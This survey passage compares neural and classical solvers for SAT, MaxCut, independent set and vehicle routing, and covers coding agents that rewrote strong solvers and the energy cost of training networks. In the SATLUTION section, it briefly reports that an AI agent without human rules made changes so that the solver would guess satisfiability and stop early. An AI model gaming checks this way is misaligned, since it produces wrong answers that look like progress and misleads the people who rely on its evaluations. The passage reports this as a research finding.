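An agent can also start from a strong existing solver instead of an empty template. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) describes an experiment in which four coding agents modified EAX, a genetic algorithm that combines pairs of good tours and is among the best heuristics for the travelling salesman problem:

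| Version of EAX | Average gap on the training problems |
|---|---|
| Original, population of 300 tours | 0.371% |
| Original, population of 100 tours | 0.022% |
| Versions rewritten by the four agents | 0.003% to 0.008% |

The middle row is a control that changes only one number in the original. The agents' rewritten versions cut the original's gap by about 98 to 99%, and the control achieves around 95% of that improvement. The rewritten versions still have less than half the control's gap. These figures come from the problems on which the agents developed their changes, so the gain on new problems could be smaller.

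In the same study, the agents also started from contest-winning or similarly strong programs for industrial problems. On a glass-cutting problem from the 2018 ROADEF challenge, an operations research competition, they reduced average waste from 5.96% to between 5.86% and 5.92%. On a problem from the 2022 challenge, the gap fell from 1.04% to 0.08% with Kimi, but only to 0.83% with DeepSeek and 0.91% with GLM.

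For MaxCut, *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) uses a language model to evolve local-search programs on weighted Barabási-Albert graphs with 200 nodes. The resulting program found larger cuts on average than programs from two other evolution methods, ReEvo and EoH, on those graphs and six other graph types, some with 800 nodes. It processed the 200-node test set in 31 seconds on 16 CPU workers, compared with a reference time of 126 seconds for ECO-DQN. The comparison does not include tabu search, the natural baseline for a new local search.

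### A rewritten SAT solver against the competition winner

The strongest result so far concerns exact SAT solvers. Most of the best ones use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets variables one by one and works out the consequences of each choice. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it, then backtracks. Unlike WalkSAT, it can also prove that a formula has no solution.

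Early attempts to improve such solvers with language models brought moderate gains. *AutoSAT* produced a solver that beat the older MiniSat on 12 of 19 test sets, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only four. *SolSearch* (2025) reports an 11% better score for Z3, the logic solver used in tests by Li and colleagues.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further with SATLUTION, which can change every file of a solver. They gave it five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. The new solver had to pass correctness checks, including independent checks of its solutions and proofs, before it ran on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition across 800 processor nodes. The results guided the next cycle.

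They then tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which SATLUTION had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 formulas within the 5,000-second limit per formula, while the 2025 winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) gives lower official counts for the winner and runner-up, 327 and 321, because the competition used different hardware. Yu and colleagues ran all the solvers on their own machines, so the comparison is fair, but it would be stronger if they had explained how they chose the three solvers from the many versions that SATLUTION produced.

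The 2025 champion, AE-Kissat-MAB, was only partly designed by humans, though Yu and colleagues describe the competition winners as human-designed. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that they used DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and ChatGPT-4.5 to rewrite the function that chooses between search strategies at each restart. A solver with AI-written code had therefore already won the official competition before SATLUTION beat it. AE-Kissat-MAB owed its lead to satisfiable formulas, solving 173 to the runner-up's 163, but the runner-up solved four more of the unsatisfiable ones.

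SATLUTION also depended on a lot of human work. Yu and colleagues wrote the test system and the initial rules, which covered basic knowledge of SAT solving and banned changes that could produce wrong answers. In a trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven failed and eight made the solver much slower. Some of the changes were attempts to make the solver guess that a formula was satisfiable and stop early.

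The evolved solvers are still classical programs. They run on a single processor thread, use conflict-driven clause learning and contain no neural network. Many of the changes refine known techniques, for example by adjusting a heuristic during the run based on how well it is working. The new code exceeds 10,000 lines, and its parts are so interdependent that Yu and colleagues could not measure what each one contributes.

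Such a result is a success both for AI as a designer of algorithms, a job that experts used to do by hand, and for the classical approach, because the program that solves the formulas is an improved classical solver. The same is true of EAX and of the local searches that agents write for MaxCut and independent set. Neural networks that replace the search now face harder competition, because they must beat classical programs that language models are helping to improve and that need no GPU once they are finished.

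Solvers that use hand-designed techniques also still win competitions. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a combination of Kissat and Satsuma won the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition. Satsuma detects symmetries in a formula so that the solver does not have to search equivalent cases repeatedly. SATLUTION had also built symmetry breaking into its solvers, using an older tool, BreakID.

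## Cases in which a learned solver beat local search

The best-documented case is ANYCSP, the network that beat tabu search in the 2024 preprint of MaxCutBench. It also found better solutions than three classical searches on large MAX-SAT problems. ANYCSP takes far fewer steps than a classical search, but each step can change every variable.

### How ANYCSP works

A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) consists of variables, a list of possible values for each, and constraints on how the values may be combined. In SAT, the values are true and false, and the constraints are the clauses. In MaxCut, the values are the two groups, and each edge is a constraint that its ends must be in different groups. In *One Model, Any CSP*, Tönshoff, Kisin and colleagues (2022) designed a graph neural network that can process any CSP, though they trained a separate copy for each type.

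The network's input is a graph with a node for every variable, every possible value and every constraint. An edge between a constraint and a value is labelled 1 if choosing that value would satisfy the constraint with all other variables unchanged, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x and y are both false, the edge between the clause "x or y" and the value "x is true" is labelled 1, and the edge between the clause and "x is false" is labelled 0. The labels therefore contain much the same information as the counts that guide WalkSAT and FMS.

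The search starts from a random assignment and repeats three steps until time runs out:

1. Run the network once to get a probability for every value of every variable.
2. Draw a new value for every variable at the same time.
3. Save the assignment if it is the best so far, and update the labels.

The network also keeps a vector for each value from one step to the next, which gives it a memory of the search.

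Simultaneous changes can conflict. In the local optimum of the six-node graph, both hubs are on the left and the cut has four edges. The hubs are interchangeable, so the network may give them the same chance of moving. If that chance is 1/2, the random draw breaks the tie half the time by moving exactly one hub. Otherwise both move or both stay, and the edge between them remains uncut. If V moves alone, the cut shrinks to three edges, but c and d can move together in the next step and raise it to five.

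Training uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for each step of

max(0, quality of the new assignment − best quality so far)

where quality is the share of constraints that hold. In the example, the step down to three edges earns nothing, and the step up to five earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. As in ECO-DQN, a worse assignment carries no penalty. When Tönshoff and colleagues rewarded the quality of each assignment directly, the search tended to get stuck. Each network trained for one to two days on 12.5 million small random problems, with 40 search steps on each.

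### Twenty minutes on MAX-SAT

For MAX-SAT, the training formulas had 100 variables and three or four literals per clause. The test formulas had 10,000 variables and up to five literals per clause, with 50 formulas of each kind. Tönshoff and colleagues compared ANYCSP with WalkSAT and two stronger local searches, CCLS and SATLike. Every solver had 20 minutes per formula. ANYCSP ran on an Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU and the classical searches on an Intel Xeon processor. The table gives the average number of unsatisfied clauses:

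| Solver | 3-SAT, 75,000 clauses | 4-SAT, 150,000 clauses | 5-SAT, 300,000 clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WalkSAT | 2,145 | 1,557 | 1,685 |
| CCLS | 1,567 | 1,323 | 1,316 |
| SATLike | 1,596 | 1,189 | 1,153 |
| ANYCSP | 1,537 | 1,126 | 1,103 |

ANYCSP leaves 2% fewer clauses unsatisfied than the best classical search on 3-SAT, 5% fewer on 4-SAT and 4% fewer on 5-SAT. The lead on 5-SAT is only 50 of the 300,000 clauses. A random assignment would leave about 9,375 clauses unsatisfied for each problem, so all the solvers removed most of the avoidable failures.

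The classical searches each made more than 100 million steps in the 20 minutes, while ANYCSP made fewer than 100,000. On 5-SAT, ANYCSP still found better solutions than any of them. The step counts exaggerate the contrast, however, because each ANYCSP step draws new values for all 10,000 variables, which adds up to as many as a billion values over the run.

Tönshoff and colleagues also tested a version of ANYCSP that can change only one variable per step, and it did worse than SATLike. In fewer than 100,000 steps, this version can change each variable only about ten times on average, which is very little for formulas of this size. The result is good evidence that ANYCSP needs to change several variables per step to beat SATLike.

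The MAX-SAT result does not show how much the learning contributes. A fair test would need a classical search that also changes many variables at once on a GPU, and none of the three baselines does this. iSCO's results on independent set suggest that such a search could do well without any training. The MAX-SAT result also appears to rest on the original experiments alone, and it covers only random formulas with far too many clauses for all of them to be satisfied.

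### ANYCSP on other problems

On satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 250 variables, ANYCSP solved 99 of 100. The classical searches probSAT and WalkSAT solved 92 and 87, and GNNSAT solved 12. The limit was ten runs of 10,000 steps rather than a fixed time, so the result does not show that ANYCSP would beat local search in equal time. A WalkSAT step flips one variable, so 10,000 steps allow an average of 40 flips per variable. At the speeds in the MAX-SAT test, a classical search makes 10,000 flips in about a tenth of a second. ANYCSP would probably need many seconds for the same number of steps, even on these smaller formulas. In the benchmark by Skenderi and colleagues, FMS had hundreds of times more flips per variable at this size and solved almost every satisfiable formula.

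On graph colouring, ANYCSP tied with HybridEA, a leading classical heuristic, with each solving 90 of 100 structured problems within 20 minutes. On 50 hard random CSPs from the RB model, which is also the source of the RB graphs, ANYCSP solved 42 and the best classical solver solved 34. The classical solvers in that second comparison were systematic constraint solvers, so the result does not show that ANYCSP beats local search.

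For MaxCut, Tönshoff and colleagues used the 35 unweighted Gset graphs with up to 10,000 nodes, with 20 parallel runs and 180 seconds per graph. ANYCSP found optimal cuts on G48 and G49, two regular grids, while PI-GNN had fallen short on G49. The next table shows by how many edges each solver fell short of the published results of breakout local search, on average:

| Solver | 800 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 2,000 nodes | 3,000 nodes or more |
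|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-DQN | 65.1 | 54.7 | 157.0 | 428.3 |
| ECORD | 8.7 | 8.8 | 39.2 | 187.8 |
| ANYCSP | 1.2 | 2.4 | 13.1 | 51.6 |

ANYCSP does much better than the other learned solvers but slightly worse than breakout local search at every graph size. Its cuts contain about 560 fewer edges in total than those of breakout local search over all 35 graphs, an average shortfall of less than 0.3% of the cut.

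Soleymani and colleagues report a much larger shortfall for ANYCSP, 0.95% overall and 1.61% on the graphs with at least 3,000 nodes. The cause is unclear, but they may have used a different trained model or fewer parallel runs. If the original figures are right, ANYCSP still finds better cuts than their much faster network, but three minutes of ANYCSP on a GPU would only roughly match breakout local search's results after one to ten seconds in their tests.

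ANYCSP's win over tabu search in the MaxCutBench preprint is consistent with these results, because tabu search is weaker than breakout local search. The abstract of the final version omits the win but does not list ANYCSP among the solvers that local search can outperform, so Nath and Kuhnle changed the emphasis rather than retracting the result.

### X2GNN against Gurobi, KaMIS and tabu search

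*Learning to Explore and Exploit with GNNs for Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization* (Acikalin, Ferber and Gomes, 2025) introduced X2GNN, which improves many solutions at once, working on pairs of solutions to the same graph. Some of its layers pass messages along the graph's edges, and others pass them between the two copies of each node, so each solution can influence the other. After every round, the program resets some node values to zero at random and runs the network again. Training needs no solved graphs and favours pairs whose solutions differ.

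In the abstract, Acikalin and colleagues claim that X2GNN consistently beats Gurobi on large graphs "under reasonable time budgets". That is a claim about a general-purpose exact solver, which spends part of its effort on proving that no better solution exists. For independent sets, they also compared X2GNN with KaMIS. The table gives average set sizes and times per graph for RB graphs with 800 to 1,200 nodes and Erdős-Rényi graphs with 700 to 800:

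| Solver | RB graphs | Erdős-Rényi graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, medium limit | 42.25, 22 s | 43.50, 120 s |
| Gurobi, 30-minute limit | 42.96, 550 s | 43.62, 1,800 s |
| X2GNN, shorter run | 42.48, 18 s | 44.43, 15 s |
| X2GNN, longer run | 42.81, 74 s | 44.91, 57 s |
| KaMIS, short limit | 42.66, 6.5 s | 43.46, 16 s |
| KaMIS, medium limit | 42.98, 18 s | 44.84, 61 s |
| KaMIS, 30-minute limit | 43.22, 381 s | 45.23, 382 s |

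On the Erdős-Rényi graphs, X2GNN finds independent sets 2% larger than KaMIS does when both have about 15 seconds. After a minute its lead is less than a tenth of a node, and after six minutes KaMIS is ahead. On the RB graphs, KaMIS is clearly better. It finds larger sets in 6.5 seconds than X2GNN does in 18, and in 18 seconds it beats X2GNN's longer run.

The win at 15 seconds is real but narrow. These graphs have an average degree of about 112, so reductions probably help KaMIS very little. Acikalin and colleagues cite the work behind ReduMIS, so they probably ran that slower variant of KaMIS. OnlineMIS or the plain local search of Andrade and colleagues would be a more natural comparison for a run of a few seconds.

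X2GNN also beat KaMIS on large random regular graphs of degree 3 and 5, in less time. It took about ten minutes on graphs with a million nodes, after training on graphs with only 1,000. The comparison did not include simulated annealing, which did very well on such graphs in the PI-GNN dispute, so KaMIS may not have been the strongest baseline at that size.

The MaxCut results look more decisive. The table shows average cuts and times on Barabási-Albert graphs:

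| Solver | 250 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, 30-minute limit | 735.3, 759 s | 2,966.6, 1,800 s |
| Tabu search | 733.8, 3 s | 2,926.6, 11.5 s |
| ANYCSP | 735.1, 2.5 s | 2,988.6, 7.4 s |
| X2GNN, shortest run | 734.2, 0.1 s | 2,985.2, 0.2 s |
| X2GNN, longest run | 735.3, 4.1 s | 2,989.3, 7.3 s |

On graphs with 1,000 nodes, X2GNN finds a larger cut in a fifth of a second than Gurobi does in half an hour. ANYCSP also beats tabu search at both sizes, in slightly less time. This result comes from a separate set of measurements and supports the MaxCutBench preprint.

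The tabu result at 1,000 nodes is suspiciously poor, though. Tabu search falls 0.2% short of the best cut at 250 nodes and 2.1% short at 1,000, where even Gurobi finds a slightly larger cut than tabu search in under a second. Each tabu step takes very little computation and the search had more than 11 seconds, so the likely causes are an unsuitable tenure or slow code. In Nath and Kuhnle's 2023 tests, tabu search's results also seemed to depend heavily on its settings. Acikalin and colleagues did not include breakout local search, so their results don't show whether X2GNN beats the best local search on MaxCut.

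### Claims from late 2025 and 2026

In weighted MAX-SAT, each clause has a weight, and the goal is to maximise the total weight of the satisfied clauses. Wan, Liu and Lai (2025) report in *Learning to Solve Weighted Maximum Satisfiability with a Co-Training Architecture* that their solver, SplitGNN, finds better solutions in less time than the leading solvers SATLike and Loandra on formulas with up to 2,000 variables and 20,000 clauses.

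SplitGNN first uses a graph neural network, trained on optimal solutions, to predict a value for every variable. A second stage, which runs on the GPU, then calculates how much changing each variable would improve the solution. It makes changes that clearly help, and otherwise adjusts the predictions by gradient descent and tries again.

This second stage is itself a search, so, as with the guided tree search of Li and colleagues, it is unclear how much the trained network adds. Starting the second stage from random values would show this. CCLS would also be a useful comparison, because it was designed for weighted problems and beat SATLike on the random 3-SAT formulas in the ANYCSP study. Until someone else repeats the existing comparison, it is promising evidence for the whole program, not for the network alone.

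For independent set and MaxCut, some of the strongest results of 2026 come from gradient methods that have no trained network. *Differentiable Repairability & Mutations for Scalable Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) presents mQO, which improves many solutions in parallel on a GPU. On nine standard graphs with 200 to 800 nodes, mQO ties with ReduMIS on eight and finds a set one node smaller on the ninth. The largest independent sets in these graphs have only 6 to 11 nodes, so the comparison can show little difference between methods.

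The MaxCut results in *Beyond Gradient Descent* (2026) have a similar limitation. The paper applies Adam, an optimiser normally used to train neural networks, to a model of an analogue computing device. This method matches the best known cuts on the first 12 Gset graphs. Plain gradient descent also matches seven of them and falls short on the others by a cut value of at most four, so these graphs are too easy to show a difference between good methods. The reported cuts are also the best from seven rounds of parameter tuning.

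Speedups depend on the baseline. In *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a network makes an exact branch-and-bound solver 7.5 times faster on one set of weighted graphs, reducing the time from 610 to 81 seconds, but the classical exact solver BiqCrunch needs only 1.2 seconds for the same graphs.

*SailSearch* (2026), a study of algorithm design with AI agents, used a much stricter test. It ran 13 configurations of classical independent-set solvers, including ReduMIS, OnlineMIS, several vertex-cover searches and two exact solvers, for eight hours on nine graphs with a known, planted solution. ReduMIS could not shrink any of the graphs, which makes them a good test of search without the help of reductions. The studies above did not compare ANYCSP or X2GNN with as broad a set of solvers.

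### What the wins have in common

All the winning networks change many variables at once or work on many solutions in parallel, so each run of the network does a lot of work, whereas ECO-DQN and GNNSAT run a network for every flip. The evidence is strongest for ANYCSP, because the version that changes one variable at a time lost. ResizeCO, which beat a single LKH-3 trial on tours of 1,000 cities, also follows many chains of exchanges in parallel.

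The winners also return to their solutions again and again, as local search does. For X2GNN, an ablation on independent sets shows how much this matters:

| Version of X2GNN | Shortfall from the best known set |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.43% |
| No reward for differing solutions | 1.81% |
| Single solutions instead of pairs | 4.01% |
| No random resets between rounds | 4.97% |

Removing the random resets from X2GNN reduces its performance the most. These resets serve the same purpose as the forced insertions in KaMIS, so much of X2GNN's success comes from a technique that classical solvers also use.

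Dense constraints may give the networks a further advantage. A classical search has to update every clause that contains the variable it flips, while a GPU can process those clauses together. In the MAX-SAT test, ANYCSP's lead was smallest on 3-SAT, where the average variable appears in about 23 clauses, compared with about 60 for 4-SAT and 150 for 5-SAT. X2GNN's short-run win over KaMIS also came on dense graphs. But density doesn't explain every win, because both networks also beat tabu search on Barabási-Albert graphs with an average degree of at most about 12.

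MAX-SAT and MaxCut also suit parallel moves because every assignment is a valid solution, so clashing changes can make the result worse but never invalid. Independent sets need a repair step or a greedy decoder, and problems whose solutions are permutations are stricter still. Soleymani and colleagues applied their parallel method to one of these, the quadratic assignment problem, in which each facility must go to a different location. The method's average gap was 26.4%, compared with 0.04% for one second of a tabu search designed for the problem. Part of that difference could be because their network makes only one pass and does not refine its solutions.

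## Explanations for the gap and the accounting of cost

Researchers have proposed several reasons why learned solvers so often lose to simple local search. A network with few layers may use information from too little of the graph, a pass through a network takes much longer than a local search flip, and random training problems may contain little worth learning. Each reason explains only some of the results. Which solver wins can also depend on which resources are counted.

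### The overlap gap property

A graph neural network with R layers decides what to do with each node using only the part of the graph within R edges of it. An algorithm with this limitation is called R-local. PI-GNN has two layers, so on a 3-regular graph each decision draws on at most 10 nodes, even if the graph has a million. Gamarnik (2023), in *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks*, argued that this locality alone prevents such networks from beating greedy algorithms on random graphs.

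The argument rests on how much the large independent sets of a random regular graph overlap. The graph has the overlap gap property if any two independent sets that are each at least θ times the size of the largest one share either at most ν₁n or at least ν₂n nodes, where ν₁ < ν₂. Nadis, in *Tackling hard computational problems*, compares this to a mountain range in which any two points above a certain height are either close together or far apart. Gamarnik and Sudan proved that large random regular graphs of high degree almost always have the property when θ is above 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 85%.

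The property is an obstacle for any algorithm that reacts only slightly to a small change in its input, as Gamarnik (2021), in *The overlap gap property*, explains. Most nodes in a large random regular graph have identical surroundings, so a network needs random starting vectors to tell them apart. Suppose that a network with R layers could reliably find independent sets above the 85% level. The proof then works roughly as follows:

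1. Run the network once and save the independent set it finds.
2. Replace the random starting vectors with new ones, one node at a time, and run the network again after each replacement.
3. Each replacement affects only decisions within R edges, which is at most 10 nodes for a two-layer network at degree 3. The overlap with the saved set therefore changes in tiny steps.
4. At the start, the overlap is complete. At the end, all the random vectors are new and the two sets have few nodes in common.

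The overlap would have to pass through the middle range at some point, which is impossible, so the network cannot find sets that large. Rahman and Virág later lowered the limit from 85% to 50% of the maximum, which greedy also achieves at very high degrees. A larger network or better training does not raise this limit as long as the number of layers stays fixed while the graph grows.

### Where the barrier applies

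The theorem holds only for sufficiently high degrees, and the test graphs are far from that range, since even random greedy finds 66% of the predicted maximum at degree 100. In the preprint, Gamarnik says it is an open question whether the overlap gap property occurs at a degree as low as 5. The theorem also places greedy and the networks under the same limit, so it could explain why PI-GNN did not beat greedy, but not why it did worse.

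PI-GNN also fits its weights to the whole graph, which could bring in information from beyond the two-edge neighbourhood. However, Gamarnik treats how a network learns its rules as irrelevant.

The theory is more favourable to networks on MaxCut. The barrier is proven for hypergraphs whose edges each join an even number of nodes, at least four. For ordinary graphs, researchers conjecture that there is no overlap gap, and local message-passing methods come close to the best possible cut at high degrees. Gamarnik acknowledges in the published version of the paper that graph neural networks might do the same. VIRAL, the small trained rule, comes within 3% of the predicted ground-state energy in 32 rounds, which is consistent with this. Gamarnik sides with Boettcher and with Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, but the theorem does not explain PI-GNN's poor results on MaxCut.

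The barrier disappears once the number of rounds grows with the graph, and that growth can be slow. On a 3-regular graph, each extra round roughly doubles the number of nodes within reach, so about 20 rounds cover most of a graph with a million nodes. For the related task of predicting how good the best solution is, *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) shows that the number of rounds must in general grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the graph's size.

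A network that uses only a fixed neighbourhood around each node can fail to find the best cut. In a bipartite graph, the nodes form two groups and every edge runs between them, so the best cut includes all edges. In an ordinary large random 3-regular graph, the best cut includes at most about 92.4% of edges. But around almost every node, a random bipartite 3-regular graph looks exactly the same as an ordinary one. A network with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers therefore cuts the same share of edges in both, on average, and misses at least about 7.6% of the edges in the bipartite graph.

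However, more rounds alone do not close the gap. Skenderi and colleagues increased the number of iterations in proportion to formula size, and their networks still solved fewer formulas than focused Metropolis search.

### How many flips fit into one network pass

A flip takes far less time than a pass through a network. The step counts from the 20-minute MAX-SAT test by Tönshoff and colleagues show how large the difference can be:

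Classical searches: 1,200 s / 100,000,000 flips = 12 microseconds per flip at most

ANYCSP: 1,200 s / 100,000 passes = 12 milliseconds per pass at least

Classical local search can make at least 1,000 flips in the time ANYCSP takes for one pass of its network, even though ANYCSP ran on a GPU. To keep up, a solver that runs its network before every flip has to make each flip as useful as about a thousand ordinary ones. ANYCSP avoids this problem by changing many variables in each pass.

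*Learning to Solve Combinatorial Graph Partitioning Problems via Efficient Exploration* (Barrett, Parsonson and Laterre, 2022) measured how much these passes slow the search on MaxCut. It compared ECO-DQN with its successor ECORD, which runs its graph network only once. With as many parallel searches as fit on the GPU, ECORD made flips 1.8 times as fast as ECO-DQN on graphs with 30 nodes, 39 times as fast at 1,000 nodes and 299 times as fast at 10,000.

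They also compared both solvers with soft greedy, a search without a network that chooses flips at random but strongly prefers those with a large gain. The table gives the ratio to the best known cut on Erdős-Rényi graphs:

| Test | Soft greedy | ECO-DQN | ECORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nodes, same number of flips | 0.958 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| 5,000 nodes, 10 seconds | 0.952 | 0.832 | 0.947 |
| 5,000 nodes, 180 seconds | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.985 |
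| 10,000 nodes, 10 seconds | 0.865 | 0.677 | 0.837 |
| 10,000 nodes, 180 seconds | 0.957 | 0.898 | 0.972 |

ECO-DQN finds clearly better cuts than soft greedy when both make the same number of flips, so its network chooses better flips. On the large graphs, however, it finds worse cuts than soft greedy when both run for the same amount of time. ECORD is slightly behind soft greedy after 10 seconds and ahead after 180, so changing the time limit alone can reverse a ranking.

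These tests differ in more than the change from equal flips to equal time. The 500-node graphs have positive and negative edge weights, and the larger ones are unweighted. For the larger tests, ECO-DQN had trained on graphs with only 200 nodes, and Barrett and colleagues tuned soft greedy separately on each graph. These choices probably widened ECO-DQN's deficit, but a solver that makes far fewer flips in the same time would be at a disadvantage even without them.

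Speed cannot explain every loss by learned solvers. When ECORD ran for an hour on the graph with 10,000 nodes, it found its best cut after 233 seconds, and that cut was still 2.2% below the best known. Networks also lost to KaMIS on independent set and to focused Metropolis search on SAT, despite having more time.

### Whether random problems contain anything to learn

Learning should help most when problems share a structure, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of a delivery company planning its daily tours. Most experiments use problems whose cities or edges are drawn independently at random, so nothing recurs from one problem to the next. There may be little to learn from such problems beyond simple rules, which would fit the finding that LTFT mostly imitated minimum-degree greedy.

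Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* by building a recurring structure into the problems. They generated a fixed set of 200, 500 or 10,000 locations and drew 100 of them at random for each problem. The training and test problems were different but drew on the same set, much as a delivery company serves different customers from the same list each day. The locations followed one of four patterns. "Uniform" spreads them evenly, "rotation" and "explosion" distort an even spread, and the fourth places all or half of them in clusters.

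The study trained four neural solvers on these problems. POMO and BQ build a route one stop at a time, SGBS adds a search to POMO, and NeuOpt learns which edges of a route to exchange. The classical solvers were LKH-3 for tours and HGS for vehicle routing, where several vehicles with limited capacity deliver from a depot. Every solver had the same time per problem.

LKH-3 beat every network on the travelling salesman problem, except that BQ led by 0.01% on one test set with a limit of 0.7 seconds. With 50 seconds per problem, the best network on each of the seven sets found tours 0.05 to 0.6% longer than LKH-3's. On vehicle routing, HGS beat every network on six of the seven sets at all three time limits. It also beat LKH-3 on all seven, by 0.2 to 1.7% with 50 seconds.

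On the remaining vehicle-routing set, POMO's routes were 2.6 to 3.9% shorter than those of HGS, and SGBS's were 4.2% shorter at the longest time limit. These margins look too large, because HGS and LKH-3 differ by at most 0.6% on that set at every time limit, and HGS came within 0.11% of the best known routes on FrontierCO's easy set. A difference in how the programs handled costs or vehicle capacities seems more likely than a 4% improvement that both classical solvers missed. The study's text also reports neural wins on a second vehicle-routing set, but its table shows HGS ahead there.

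A comparison of two versions of the same network is more informative. Thyssens and colleagues trained POMO, SGBS and NeuOpt once on the recurring locations and once on new locations from the same pattern, then tested both versions on problems with recurring locations. The table counts how many of the three solvers did better after training on the recurring ones:

| Pattern | Travelling salesman | Vehicle routing |
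|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Explosion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Clustered | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uniform | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The recurring locations helped in 13 of 24 cases. They helped consistently on two patterns and usually hurt on the others, including the clustered pattern, which most resembles real customers.

The number of locations does not support the explanation either. When a set has only 200 locations, each problem uses half of them, so the same locations keep recurring. When it has 10,000, each location appears in only 1% of problems. Yet for all three patterns tested with both smaller and larger sets, the best network was further behind LKH-3 on the smaller sets, with 50 seconds per problem. The sets also differ in other ways, and Thyssens and colleagues evaluated each model only once.

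Networks do poorly on unfamiliar graphs and cities, so training on the right kind of problem clearly matters. The evidence that recurring structure would let them overtake classical solvers is much weaker. FrontierCO's real-world problems do not settle the question, because the networks had not trained on those cities or customers.

### The amortised efficiency threshold

A trained network may solve each problem cheaply, but the training itself can take days. Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, calculates how many problems a network must solve before the energy it saves repays the energy spent on training:

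N = D / (e_h − e_a)

Here D is the energy used to train the network, and e_h and e_a are the energy per problem used by the classical solver and the network. Networks usually process problems in batches, so e_a is the energy for a batch divided by the number of problems in it. After N problems, the network has used D + N·e_a in total and the classical solver N·e_h, and the formula gives the N at which these totals are equal. If e_a is at least as large as e_h, the network never makes up for the energy used in training.

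The comparison makes sense only if both solvers are good enough for the job. Afifi's main tests require the average gap to the best known routes to be below 5%, and also the gap that 95% of problems stay under. The test problem is vehicle routing with 50 or 100 customers. The networks are the attention model and a graph neural network, each trained on 4 million random problems. These are the results on a workstation:

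| Solver | Energy, 50 customers | Average gap | Energy, 100 customers | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 6.60 J | 1.78% | 14.09 J | 3.23% |
| Graph neural network | 6.66 J | 1.53% | 14.43 J | 2.50% |
| HGS, 10 seconds | 40.69 J | 0.00% | 40.74 J | 0.01% |
| HGS, 10 or 30 iterations | 0.184 J | 1.96% | 1.025 J | 2.88% |

Training the attention model for 50 customers took 4.62 million joules, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. Compared with a 10-second HGS run, it saves 40.69 − 6.60 = 34.09 joules per problem. The break-even point is therefore

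4,620,000 / 34.09 ≈ 135,500 problems

A company that solves 1,000 such problems a day would reach it in about four and a half months. For 100 customers, the attention model needs about 1.05 million problems.

In the last row of the table, HGS meets the 5% requirement at 50 customers after only 10 iterations, using about one thirty-sixth of the attention model's energy. At 100 customers, it finds shorter routes than the attention model after 30 iterations, with about a fourteenth of the energy. None of the networks that met the requirement used less energy than these short runs, so using one instead could never save enough energy to offset its training.

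A 10-second run uses more energy than is needed to meet a 5% requirement, because it finds almost perfect routes and the formula does not count the extra quality. A company that needs such routes could not use the networks, since none of them met even a 3% requirement on the workstation. With a looser limit of 10%, a fast version of the graph neural network uses less energy per problem than the lowest-energy HGS run that meets the limit, but it must solve about 103 million problems before the savings offset the energy used to train it.

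### How accounting can reverse a ranking

Small decisions about what to include can matter, as in Min's dispute with Xia and colleagues over the time needed to save and load heatmaps, but training is usually a much larger item. Afifi's figure covers a single training run and leaves out developing the network and searching for good settings. Including all five training runs on the workstation would raise the break-even point from 135,500 problems to about 677,000. Retraining can remove the advantage. If the company retrained the network after every 100,000 problems, each cycle would save 3.4 million joules in solving but use 4.6 million in training.

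Shorter training would reduce the networks' energy use. The graph neural network for 50 customers met the 5% requirement after 40 of its 200 training rounds, using about a fifth of the energy of full training.

Batch size can also determine which solver uses less energy. With 100 customers and 16-bit arithmetic, the graph neural network used 14.43 joules per problem in batches of 64, well below the energy used by the 10-second HGS run. In batches of 256, the computation exceeded the GPU's 20 GB of memory, and the energy rose to 95.48 joules per problem, more than twice that of HGS. Small batches may also be inefficient, but large ones take time to fill. If one request arrives every second, the first request in a batch of 64 waits about a minute before the network starts.

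A change of hardware reversed another of Afifi's comparisons. With 100 customers and standard 32-bit arithmetic, the attention model used 45.5 joules per problem on the workstation, more than the 10-second HGS run, so it could never offset the energy used to train it. On a server with an Nvidia GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module, the model used about 32 joules and HGS used 169. The model's savings there offset its training energy after about 140,000 problems or slightly more. The server's power sensor covers the whole module, so the HGS figure includes the electricity that the idle GPU drew. On the workstation, Afifi counted only the processor for HGS, as if the company had no GPU.

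The same issue affects comparisons of running time, such as ResizeCO's lead over LKH-3 on a single processor core. Other differences are too large for hardware to explain. In the graph-colouring tests by Skenderi and colleagues, rPI-GNN averaged 61 seconds on an Nvidia V100 GPU for graphs with 1,024 nodes and three colours, while Focused Metropolis search took 0.006 seconds on a single CPU.
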